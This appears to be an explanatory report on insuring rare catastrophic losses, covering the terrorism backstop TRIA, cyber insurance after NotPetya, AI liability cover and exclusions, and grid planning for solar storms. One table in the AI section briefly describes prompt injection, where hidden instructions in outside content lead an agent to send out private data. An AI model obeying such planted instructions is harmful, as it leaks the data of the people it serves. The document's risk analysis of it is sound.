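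A loss history would have given insurers little warning of the scale of losses from the September 11 attacks. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had cost them about $510 million, less than a fiftieth of the 2001 losses after adjusting for inflation.

Reinsurers bore the heaviest losses. They had no public data or models for setting a price, and most stopped covering terrorism within months. Insurers that sell directly to businesses then asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism, as they had long excluded war, and most regulators agreed. For much of 2002, businesses could buy terrorism insurance only at very high prices, if at all. Many property deals require it, so people feared that construction would stall, although Webel describes the evidence of economic harm as largely anecdotal.

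In Britain, a record of past attacks did not make reinsurers willing to bear the largest possible one. Insurers there had two decades of losses from Irish republican bombings to study when a bomb damaged the Baltic Exchange in London in 1992. Reinsurers also withdrew there, and in 1993 the government agreed to back a new mutual reinsurer, Pool Re.

### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act divides a loss

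Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002 as a three-year measure. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government pays part of the losses from a large attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), insurers pay no premium for this federal cover. Under the current terms, a claim goes through six steps:

1. Certification. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies the event as an act of terrorism. It must have caused more than $5 million in losses.
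2. Trigger. The government pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million.
3. Deductible. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its annual premiums from the lines of insurance that TRIA covers.
4. Federal share. The government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible, and the insurer pays 20%.
5. Cap. Neither the government nor insurers have to pay for losses beyond an industry total of $100 billion.
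6. Recoupment. The Treasury recovers some or all of its payments through surcharges on commercial policies.

If an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premium loses $700 million in a certified attack, that loss alone meets the industry trigger.

| Part of the loss | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $200m (deductible) | $200m | $0 |
| Remaining $500m | $100m | $400m |
| Total | $300m | $400m |

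If the same loss fell equally on seven insurers of that size, each would lose $100 million, which is less than its $200 million deductible, so the government would pay nothing. The programme protects individual insurers from concentrated losses, the kind that accumulation risk produces.

If total insured losses are below a set amount, $42.7 billion in 2022, the Treasury must also collect 140% of what it paid. In the example, it would collect $560 million through a surcharge on commercial policyholders across the country, including many whose insurers had no losses. Because the surcharge is based on losses that have already occurred, the government can charge for the federal share under TRIA without anyone estimating how often attacks happen.

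Taxpayers may bear part of the cost of a very large attack. If a $100 billion loss fell on insurers in proportion to their premiums, their deductibles would total about $44 billion, based on Webel's figure for 2020. Insurers would also pay a fifth of the rest, bringing their total to about $55 billion, and the government would pay the remaining $45 billion or so. The Treasury could recover that money but would not have to, because insurers would already have borne more than the set amount. If the loss fell on fewer insurers, the government would pay more.

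### What terrorism models estimate

Insurers still need a price for the part they bear. Several firms that modelled hurricanes for insurers released terrorism models within about a year of the attacks. A hurricane model can take its frequencies from more than a century of storm records. A terrorism model builds up its estimate from other information:

- Analysts list possible targets, such as government buildings, landmarks and stadiums.
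- They list types of attack, from vehicle bombs to chemical and nuclear weapons.
- Experts, including former intelligence officials, judge how often terrorists might attempt each type and which targets they would prefer.
- Engineers calculate the damage at different distances, which the insurer matches to the buildings and workers it covers.

Security measures complicate the third step. If police guard one landmark more closely, attackers may choose another, so each target's risk depends partly on how well others are protected.

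Suppose an insurer covers three buildings near a landmark for $300 million, $200 million and $500 million. The model estimates that a truck bomb would destroy 80%, 50% and 10% of their value, for a loss of $390 million. If the experts expect one such bomb in the country every ten years, and think one in a thousand would hit this landmark, the expected loss is $39,000 a year. If they expect one every hundred years, it is $3,900. The experts' opinion of how often bombs occur therefore changes the price tenfold, even though the estimated damage is the same.

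As with the Lloyd's disaster scenarios, the insurer can use the $390 million figure to limit its exposure without knowing how often attacks will happen. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the heads of the main American financial regulators, reported in 2006 that insurers had become much better at measuring their accumulated exposure but had little confidence in the models' frequency estimates.

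The Treasury also asks insurers to estimate their losses from a specified attack. One question from its 2024 data collection, quoted in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), describes a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a radioactive source at a street corner in Atlanta, including the wind direction. Insurers have to estimate property damage, lost business and injured workers' medical costs. Some of these losses are hard to calculate even with the attack specified, because they depend on how long the authorities keep people out of contaminated buildings. Carpenter and colleagues want some teams to write similar scenarios for AI and others to price them, but the probabilities would still come from judgement.

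Insurers have barely been able to test the price of terrorism insurance against actual claims. Webel reports that they earned $3.7 billion in terrorism premiums in 2019, about 1.7% of their premiums in the lines TRIA covers. At that rate, premiums would cover a $50 billion attack about every 14 years, ignoring expenses, investment income and the federal share.

No attack has been certified in the 24 years since TRIA became law. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a certified attack as often as every eight years, though most such attacks would be far smaller than the 2001 attack. If the record began in January 2001, it would include a $50 billion loss, and the average cost would be about $2 billion a year. Nobody can tell from this evidence whether insurers have overcharged or undercharged.

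### Renewing the programme before it expires

Congress has extended the temporary programme four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It has generally reduced the government's share, although in 2007 it expanded the programme to cover attacks by domestic terrorists. The 2015 law gradually cut the federal share from 85% to 80% and raised the trigger from $100 million to $200 million.

Insurers and property companies support the programme, while the Consumer Federation of America has questioned whether insurers still need it. About 78% of policyholders bought terrorism cover in 2019, but the calm market since 2002 doesn't show whether insurers need the programme, because they have been selling cover with federal support and without a major attack.

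The programme will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend it to 2034 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two bills set different thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026).

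The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million in 2029. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, the bill would also require the Treasury to announce within 30 days of an event that it was considering certification, and to decide within 90 days of that announcement. Insurers would then know sooner whether to expect federal money.

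There were no reports of a final law by early December 2026. Bills that have not become law when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027 must start again (The Indian Express, *US Congress lame-duck session explained*, 2026). Congress would then have almost a year to pass a new bill before the programme expired.

### How insurers set the first cyber prices

Insurers began selling cyber policies in the late 1990s, and AIG offered one of the first in 1997. Early policies mainly covered claims by third parties, such as customers who lost money because of a firm's security failure.

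In 2003 a California law began requiring organisations to tell people when someone might have stolen their personal data, and other states followed. Firms now faced similar bills after each breach, for letters, lawyers and credit monitoring, which gave them a reason to buy insurance. The laws also helped to create data for the insurance market, because outsiders could count breaches that firms might otherwise have kept quiet.

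Many insurers priced cyber cover with little claims experience. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues studied documents that insurers had filed with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California. Some acknowledged that they had too little data for the usual methods. They relied on published surveys, competitors' rates, rates for other kinds of liability insurance and their underwriters' judgement.

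The simplest policies, often for small businesses, had a flat price. Others started from a base price that depended on the customer's revenue or assets, then multiplied it by factors for the customer's industry, the amount of cover and the deductible. Some insurers also included a factor for security. The customer's size affected the price more than its security measures did, much as size does in the Basel formula for banks.

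For example, an insurer might set a base price of $10,000 for a clinic with $50 million in revenue. It might multiply this by 1.2 because medical records are sensitive and by 0.9 because the clinic makes good backups, giving a price of $10,800. Each factor can be a guess. If the insurer copied its base price from a competitor that also guessed, their similar prices are not evidence that either is right.

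Cyber insurers could start with rough prices because they capped their payments, usually sold cover for one year at a time, and soon received claims. An insurer that receives 200 independent claims in its first year can estimate their annual frequency to within about 14%, so it can correct a badly wrong price at the next renewal. Terrorism insurers have had no comparable chance to correct their prices from claims.

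### NotPetya and the policies that did not mention cyber

On 27 June 2017, the Russian military released malicious software through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software, which researchers named NotPetya, looked like ransomware but destroyed data even if the victim paid. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the US government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

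The American drug company Merck lost the use of more than 40,000 computers and put its losses at about $1.4 billion. It claimed under property policies that covered "all risks" and did not exclude cyber attacks. Insurers use the term "silent cyber" for cyber losses under policies that were not written with cyber attacks in mind. Several of Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

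A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals judges held that the exclusion applied only to military action, not to an attack on a private company through accounting software. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

Property Claim Services, which compiles insurers' losses, estimated the insured cost of NotPetya at more than $3 billion and attributed about 90% of it to silent cyber, meaning losses under policies that weren't written to cover cyber attacks. Property insurers had repeated their mistake from before 2001, when they covered terrorism without pricing it or tracking how much they could lose.

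After NotPetya, Lloyd's of London required insurers in its market to state in their property policies, from 2020, whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. Leung and colleagues see the same ambiguity in policies that do not mention AI. Clear wording reduces disputes and lets insurers count their exposure, but an exclusion leaves policyholders to bear the loss unless they buy separate cover.

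### Ransomware losses and state-backed attacks

Insurers that deliberately sold cyber policies also struggled. The rating agency Fitch reported that claims and related legal costs equaled 73% of premiums for standalone cyber policies in the United States in 2020, before other expenses, up from an average of 42% over the previous five years. Ransomware was the main cause, and the growth in attacks had made older claims a poor guide to current ones.

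Cyber insurers raised prices quickly. The broker Marsh reported that US prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130% higher than a year earlier. Insurers also reduced ransomware cover and began to require safeguards such as a second check at login and backups kept separate from the main network.

Claims fell back to about 43% of premiums in 2022, but this does not prove that the safeguards worked. Doubling prices halves that percentage even if claims stay the same, and ransomware payments also fell that year for other reasons.

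Repricing could not protect insurers from a single attack that hit thousands of customers at once. In August 2022, Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. These policies must exclude losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. They must also exclude losses from war, unless they already have a separate war exclusion.

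Under these terms, Merck's cover for a repeat of NotPetya could depend on the wording of its policy. The attack seriously disrupted Ukraine, but Merck's computers were mostly elsewhere, and Lloyd's requires each policy to make clear whether it excludes losses on computers outside the affected country. Policies must also set out how the insurer and customer will decide whether a state was responsible. The British and American governments did not publicly blame Russia for NotPetya until February 2018, almost eight months after the attack.

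### Who bears the largest losses

Cyber insurers now have thousands of claims a year to study, so they can estimate the cost of ordinary breaches and ransomware attacks. But they have no record of an event as large as the ones they fear most, such as a long failure of a major cloud provider.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gave cyber insurers a partial test in July 2024. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows devices. CyberCube, a modelling firm, put the cost to cyber insurers at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, which the market could absorb. But CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours and many customers recovered within days, so the incident provides little evidence about an attack that destroys data or keeps systems offline for weeks.

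Cyber accumulation is also harder to measure than terrorism accumulation. A terrorism insurer can draw a circle around a target and add up the buildings it insures within it. A cyber insurer's customers may be on different continents and still depend on the same software, and some do not know all of their suppliers' suppliers.

Insurers in either market do not bear the largest losses alone. The federal government shares the cost of a certified terrorist attack up to the $100 billion cap. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that TRIA can apply to standalone cyber policies, but the attack must still qualify as terrorism, which requires an intention to coerce American civilians or influence the US government. Malware that spread from a war between two other countries might not qualify.

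When a cyber attack falls outside the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), reinsurers take part of the loss, and policyholders bear whatever their policies exclude. Investors have also begun to take a small share. In January 2023 the insurer Beazley sold a $45 million cyber catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose money if a very large event occurs. Investors price such bonds using modelled probabilities, which depend heavily on expert judgement for the most extreme events, as they do for terrorism.

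## How insurers are treating AI

AI has put insurers in much the same position as terrorism did in 2001 and cyber attacks in 2017. They already cover some AI losses under policies that don't mention AI. Many have now filed to exclude those losses, and a few sell separate cover for them, although they have no claims record to base its price on.

### What older policies cover by silence

Most business insurance policies describe the harm they cover without specifying what tool must cause it. If an AI system causes a covered harm, the insurer may have to pay. The table uses examples from the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026).

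| Loss | Older policies that may cover it |
|---|---|
| A self-driving vehicle injures someone | General liability, product liability |
| A hiring tool discriminates against applicants | Employment practices, directors and officers |
| A company overstates what its AI can do and investors sue | Directors and officers, cyber |
| A system misuses fingerprints or face scans | Cyber, technology errors and omissions, general liability |
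| A logistics platform fails and stops deliveries | Cyber, property |

Directors and officers insurance pays when people sue a company's leaders over how they ran it. Errors and omissions insurance pays when a firm's mistakes cost a client money.

A loss may go unpaid even when several policies seem to cover it. Suppose criminals imitate a finance director on a video call and persuade an employee to transfer $20 million. The cyber insurer may reply that nobody broke into the company's computers. The crime insurer may dispute whether a synthetic video counts as a "direct" communication, a question that Leung and colleagues describe as unsettled.

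The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent in this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. Insurers have usually not charged for this risk or measured how much of it they hold.

### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. Three of its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers a business against claims that it injured someone or damaged their property.

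| Form | Cover it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or finished work |

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts exclusions for claims "arising out of" AI use with narrower ones that apply only to claims "for" a particular loss. Under the broader wording, if a builder uses AI for one design decision and does everything else by hand, an insurer could still refuse a claim to which that decision contributed.

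The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader "absolute" exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. According to Insurance Journal, it also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A company that uses no AI itself could therefore lose cover because it didn't notice that a supplier's report was AI-generated.

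Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies by mid-2026. The figure comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. According to Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. The records cover several lines of insurance besides general liability, and an insurer that files the same form in 30 states presumably accounts for 30 of them.

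An exclusion in force is one that an insurer may add to its policies, so the count does not show how many policies contain one. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and a spokesman later said that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law later described the rollout as limited. But the count leaves out most insurers that sell outside the states' filing system, where exclusions may also be spreading.

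Competition may slow the adoption of AI exclusions. In October 2026 the broker Marsh told leading insurers that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. But a business that accepts an exclusion may have trouble buying the cover back. Trades Coverage found no insurer filing with the states that sells contractors a standalone product to replace the excluded cover.

### What insurers sell instead

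Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. An AI supplier guarantees its customers a certain level of accuracy, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Its cover for model errors now has limits of up to $50 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, advertises $50 million of cover for failures of AI agents. Armilla AI (2026), which sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers, raised its limit to $25 million in January and covers model errors, harmful outputs, agents' mistakes and leaked data.

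Buyers have to check what counts as AI under these policies. Some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, which could leave a gap if the supplier replaces that model during the year. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain.

None of the specialist AI policies that Leung and colleagues studied has a published claims record, so insurers need other evidence to set a price, and they often test the model. Suppose a supplier guarantees that its fraud detector will be wrong in no more than 2% of cases. The insurer runs 10,000 old cases through it and finds 100 errors, so it estimates the error rate at 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. If the contract fixes what the insurer pays when the rate goes above 2%, the insurer also knows how large a claim would be. It still has to judge how quickly the detector will get worse as criminals change their methods.

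An agent that can take many different actions is harder to test this way, so insurers also audit the customer's controls. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, and Armilla has an independent party certify the system. Audits can help an insurer choose between customers, but without claims data, nobody can yet show how much less the better-rated customers lose.

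Insurers can also estimate the likely size of a loss from other incidents, such as data breaches and software failures. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines such estimates with a record of what an agent does.

### A proposed price for an agent's mistakes

Xu and colleagues price each task separately, because the same agent can be harmless in a test system and ruinous in a finance department. They score every action the agent takes for how many things it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs and how clearly someone could trace a loss to it. They then multiply the result by a score for how hard the action is to reverse, so an action that only reads data adds nothing. The average and the worst scores together determine the probability of a loss. The expected claim is

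p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

Here p is the probability of a loss, v reflects how clearly the loss can be traced to the agent, and ρ is the share the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the limit, and E is the average over possible losses. Suppose a task has a 1% chance of causing a $150,000 loss, v is 0.8, the customer bears 10%, the deductible is $10,000, and the limit is $100,000. The loss above the deductible is $140,000, which the limit caps at $100,000, so the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $720.

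On 25,000 simulated tasks, the average pricing error was $569 with this method, compared with $17,700 when every customer paid the same price. But the researchers generated the losses from their own rules, so the improvement reflects how much customers differ under those rules and is weak evidence about real claims. On real coding tasks, the score predicted failure modestly well. Given one failed task and one successful one, it ranked the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

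The method did better at deciding which tasks a person should check. In 1,000 real coding tasks, controls based on it cut the average estimated loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They matched the protection of a panel of AI reviewers while sending 19% of tasks for review, compared with the panel's 51%.

Even with accurate prices, the simulated insurer had to charge extra for extreme losses to stay solvent. The largest extra charge raised its chance of covering a period's claims and costs from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers then bought the insurance.

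Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their loss sizes come from public incidents rather than insurers' claims, and that they used 31 of those incidents to set the dollar scale. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts. The researchers therefore offer their results for comparing policies, not as final prices. The real tasks they used were mostly coding, although demand for insurance may be strongest in fields such as finance and healthcare.

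The method also applies only to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions. An agent that sets its own goals has no comparable past tasks, so an insurer cannot group its cases as Knight thought necessary for measuring a risk.

### Covered, silent, excluded and uninsurable

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, making 1,430 combinations. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461. Of these, the researchers coded 53% as covered, 28% as silent and 20% as excluded. They relied mainly on public materials, including marketing, and treated the 53% covered as an upper bound.

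Several products cover invented answers, copyright infringement and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from a model's training data. Silent threats include "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI tools without approval. The researchers treat exclusions as a choice by particular insurers, since others cover many of the same threats. They place three threats outside conventional insurance:

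| Threat | Obstacle to insurance |
|---|---|
| An agent can read private data, receives content from strangers and can send messages out | An attacker can hide instructions in that content and have the agent send out the data. The weakness comes from how the customer set up the agent, not from chance. |
| A company misleads people about its AI ("AI-washing") | The company does it deliberately. |
| Many businesses depend on a few AI models | One failure can produce claims from all of them, and a premium that covered the worst case would cost more than they would pay. |

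The customer can largely fix the agent's weakness by removing one of its three abilities. Insurers have long refused to cover deliberate deception. Leung and colleagues think only the dependence on a few models is a new problem for insurance.

Even a small risk can be uninsurable if insurers can't estimate how often losses will happen. Some AI losses have been small, such as the combined $400,000 that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid American regulators in 2024 for misleading claims about AI. But if a $1 million loss could happen once in ten years or once in a thousand, the fair annual premium could be anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000. Insurers do cover Florida windstorms, which cost them billions, because they can estimate how often the storms happen and spread the losses among reinsurers.

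Insurers' retreat from AI is therefore evidence that they struggle to price it or want to charge for it separately. Neither their retreat nor their willingness to sell cover is an estimate of how dangerous AI is. A companion paper to Leung and colleagues' study compared the threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered drift, which caused none of the incidents, while three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

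### Why shared models create accumulation risk

Many businesses build their AI tools on foundation models, large general-purpose models from a few developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A faulty update to one model could cause errors at thousands of firms on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a failure that hits many companies at once.

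Selling more policies does not solve this. Suppose the average claim per customer is A in an ordinary year and B in a year when the shared model fails, which has probability q. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(B − A)²

instead of zero. If A is $1,000, B is $50,000 and q is 1%, the expected claim is $1,490 a year and its standard deviation stays near $4,900, however many customers the insurer has. With 10,000 customers, premiums equal to expected claims would bring in $14.9 million a year, and a failure would cost $500 million.

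As with cyber insurance, selling in different regions or industries does little to spread an insurer's risk if its customers all depend on the same supplier. The insurer can cap what it pays for any one developer's failure, but its customers then bear the rest of the loss.

### What Anthropic told investors

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. It added that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all.

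Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in an IPO filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings, who says long lists are common. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

Anthropic's disclosures about existing liabilities are more informative. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit. The settlement alone was 30 times Munich Re's $50 million limit.

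George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Insurers that specialise in AI cover estimate those companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

### The case for and against a government backstop

Some industry officials want the US government to cover part of the largest AI liabilities. The main argument is that private insurers cannot hold enough capital for a loss that hits thousands of customers at once. If the developer could not pay either, injured people might get nothing. A government can borrow to pay claims and recover the money later, as the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) allows.

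The main objection to a government backstop is that developers would take less care if taxpayers bore their worst losses. An AI developer decides how to train, test and release its models, so it has more control over the risk than a business insured against terrorism has over attacks. Leung and colleagues rate this problem as more serious for a backstop than for any of the five alternatives they consider. To limit it, they suggest large deductibles and rules against free-riding.

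The objection is weaker for a backstop that covers only businesses using AI, because they do not control how a developer builds its model. But the backstop could still reduce their incentive to keep a second supplier ready.

A law modelled on TRIA would also need a definition of an AI catastrophe and a way to certify one. TRIA shares losses that insurers have already agreed to cover, so a similar law for AI would do little for businesses whose policies exclude AI. Congress would have to require insurers to offer AI cover, as it did for terrorism, or pay victims directly.

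Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, if at all, because no AI failure has yet caused losses large enough to force the government to act. Some developers already promise to cover certain copyright claims against their customers, and businesses can already arrange a second supplier. Groups of similar businesses could set up a mutual insurer to pay their ordinary losses and buy reinsurance for larger ones. Catastrophe bonds would need an agreed trigger for payment, but a measure such as the length of a model's outage may not match customers' losses.

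## How electric utilities plan for rare events that could disable the grid

Insurance and government backstops can pay for a loss but cannot restore power, so electric utilities plan mainly for the physical event. They have long records of ordinary equipment failures but almost none of severe solar storms or coordinated attacks. For some of these rare hazards, regulators specify an event the grid must withstand and do not require utilities to estimate how likely it is.

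### Outage records and the loss of a single element

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a not-for-profit body, writes and enforces reliability rules for the grid in the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. It also collects outage statistics, which power plant operators use to study rare breakdowns. *Is Your Power Plant Headed for a HILP?* describes 25 years of records from more than 5,000 generating units.

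Planners use outage rates to decide how much spare capacity a region needs. A common North American target is to run short of power on no more than one day in ten years. The reserve margin is the capacity above expected peak demand that meets this target.

Suppose demand reaches 10,000 MW on 50 days a year and is much lower on the rest. The region has 100 MW units, each with a 5% chance of being out of service on any day. If breakdowns are independent, the region would fall short on about two days in ten years with 112 units and 0.8 days with 113. The region therefore needs a reserve margin of 13%.

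Suppose a severe freeze also disables 20 units for five peak days once in 20 years. The average outage rate rises by only about 0.01 percentage points, but the expected shortage rises to 3.3 days in ten years. A planner who looked only at the average would miss the problem. In February 2021, a freeze disabled much of the generation in Texas at the same time, and millions of homes lost power.

Planners also have to make sure the network can deliver the power. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must keep working after it loses any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator. If three parallel lines can each carry 500 MW, operators can send only 1,000 MW along them in total, because the other two must carry everything if one fails.

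Planners can use a computer model to check the failure of each grid element on its own, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A grid with 1,000 elements has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and more than 166 million sets of three. NERC's planning standard therefore names particular combinations to check. According to *Framework for Modeling High-Impact, Low-Frequency Power Grid Events to Support Risk-Informed Decisions* (Veeramany, Unwin and colleagues, 2015), the most severe cases in the standard's 2014 version included the loss of two generating stations in a wide area, or of all the lines along one route. That version did not cover events that could disable a substantial fraction of a region's equipment, such as extreme earthquakes.

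### The 2010 report on high-impact, low-frequency events

In November 2009 NERC and the US Department of Energy held a closed workshop on such events with about 110 people from government and the industry. Their report, NERC and the U.S. Department of Energy's *High-Impact, Low-Frequency Event Risk to the North American Bulk Power System* (2010), concentrates on three groups of threats:

- coordinated cyber and physical attacks;
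- pandemics;
- geomagnetic storms, and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon detonated high in the atmosphere.

Some of the rare events that could disable the grid had never happened on a large scale, and the NERC report treats their probability as difficult to measure. It recommends balancing prevention, resilience and restoration instead of ranking the events by expected loss. Power Magazine's *NERC Report* counts 19 proposals for action. One is for utilities to review how they would run power plants with many staff off sick, using lessons from the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. Another is for a task force on geomagnetic storms.

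ASIS International's *Report Ponders How to Keep the Lights on* (2010) quotes a report's statement that "fully protecting the system from a coordinated attack is not possible." After a large enough attack, operators might have to restore the grid as separate islands, or give customers power in turns. A utility can prepare for both without knowing who will attack or when, but it needs generators that can start without outside power, spare equipment and staff who have practised these procedures.

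### How a solar storm blacked out Quebec

A geomagnetic storm begins when material from the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the ground, which engineers measure in volts per kilometre (V/km). This electric field drives unwanted current through long transmission lines and their transformers.

The current can overheat the transformers and makes them draw more reactive power, which grid equipment needs to maintain its electric and magnetic fields. If the grid cannot supply enough reactive power, its voltage falls. A storm can cover a continent, so many transformers can draw too much reactive power at once.

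*In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm*, by the utility Hydro-Québec, describes voltage fluctuations on 12 March and a complete blackout early the next morning. The lines from the James Bay power stations had seven static compensators, devices that steady the voltage, and all seven shut down in less than a minute. The lines failed seconds later. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology puts the loss within Quebec at about 19,400 MW. Restoring service took more than nine hours.

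Planning for the loss of one compensator would not have covered this event, because the compensators served as backups for each other and the same storm disabled them all.

### Deriving a 1-in-100-year storm from 21 years of data

In May 2013 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC in the United States, ordered it to write standards for geomagnetic storms. NERC's board adopted the first version of the planning standard, TPL-007, in December 2014, according to NERC's *Project 2013-03 Geomagnetic Disturbance Mitigation*. FERC approved it in September 2016.

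The standard needed a storm for utilities to plan against. NERC's *Benchmark Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2016) explains how the engineers chose one:

1. They took magnetic measurements from northern Europe, recorded every ten seconds between 1993 and 2013.
2. They calculated the electric field each disturbance would have produced in Quebec's ground, which conducts electricity poorly and so gives strong fields.
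3. They averaged the results over areas about 500 km wide, because they wanted to study threats to the whole grid.
4. They extended the pattern of strong fields to the level that a storm would exceed about once in 100 years.

The engineers first extended the curve by eye, which gave a range of 3 to 8 V/km. They then fitted a statistical distribution to the days when the field exceeded 1 V/km, allowing for the Sun's 11-year cycle. The fit gave a central estimate of 3.7 V/km and a 95% upper limit of 5.8 V/km. NERC chose 8 V/km, which it considered conservative.

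The data began four years after the Quebec blackout, so they did not include the 1989 storm that had prompted much of the concern. NERC also considered longer records of storm strength, including the 1859 Carrington event. One analysis estimated that a storm like the one in 1989 occurs once in 30 to 100 years, and a Carrington event once in 70 to 600 years. But NERC could not convert these records directly into electric fields in the ground. It used the 1989 storm only to model how the field in its design storm rises and falls over time.

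Extrapolating from 21 years to 100 is a much smaller step than using ten years of losses to estimate a one-in-1,000-year loss, as the old Basel models did. Engineers also understand much of the physics. Even so, *Review of the GMD Benchmark Event in TPL-007-1* (Rivera and Backhaus, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2015) used the same network of instruments and reached a very different estimate, an average of 13.2 V/km across eight stations, with a range of 8.4 to 16.6 V/km.

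Rivera and Backhaus objected that NERC had counted every ten-second reading as a separate event. A single surge contributed many weaker readings as it rose and fell, which made strong fields look rarer than they were. NERC's formal analysis in 2016 used daily maximums, which avoids most of this problem. The two results still differ, partly because Rivera and Backhaus assumed a heavier tail and did not average over large areas.

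FERC told NERC not to rely only on averages, so NERC added a second design storm for local peaks that last two to five minutes. NERC's *Supplemental Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2017) describes this storm. The table compares the estimates of a 1-in-100-year field.

| Estimate | Area measured | Field (V/km) |
|---|---|---|
| NERC, central estimate | Average over about 500 km | 3.7 |
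| NERC, 95% upper limit | Average over about 500 km | 5.8 |
| NERC, first design storm | Average over about 500 km | 8 |
| NERC, central estimate | Single stations | About 7 |
| NERC, second design storm | Single stations | 12 |
| Rivera and Backhaus, average | Single stations | 13.2 |

In March 2017, the engineers' draft figure for the second design storm was 17 V/km, according to meeting notes from NERC (2017). By October they had settled on a weaker storm of 12 V/km.

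### What utilities must do with the design storm

A utility adjusts the design storm for its location:

local field = 8 × α × β

Here α falls with distance from the magnetic pole, and β depends on the local ground. In NERC's example, an area at 55° magnetic latitude has an α of 0.56. If its ground matches Quebec's, β is 1 and the utility has to plan for 4.5 V/km. If the ground conducts less well and β is 1.17, it has to plan for 5.2 V/km.

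The adjustment for latitude is also disputed. NERC's formula cuts the field to about 40% of its northern value at about 52° geomagnetic latitude, near New York City, but Rivera and Backhaus found a peak in magnetic activity there in the strongest storms they studied. This evidence is weak because their most extreme groups contained only one storm each.

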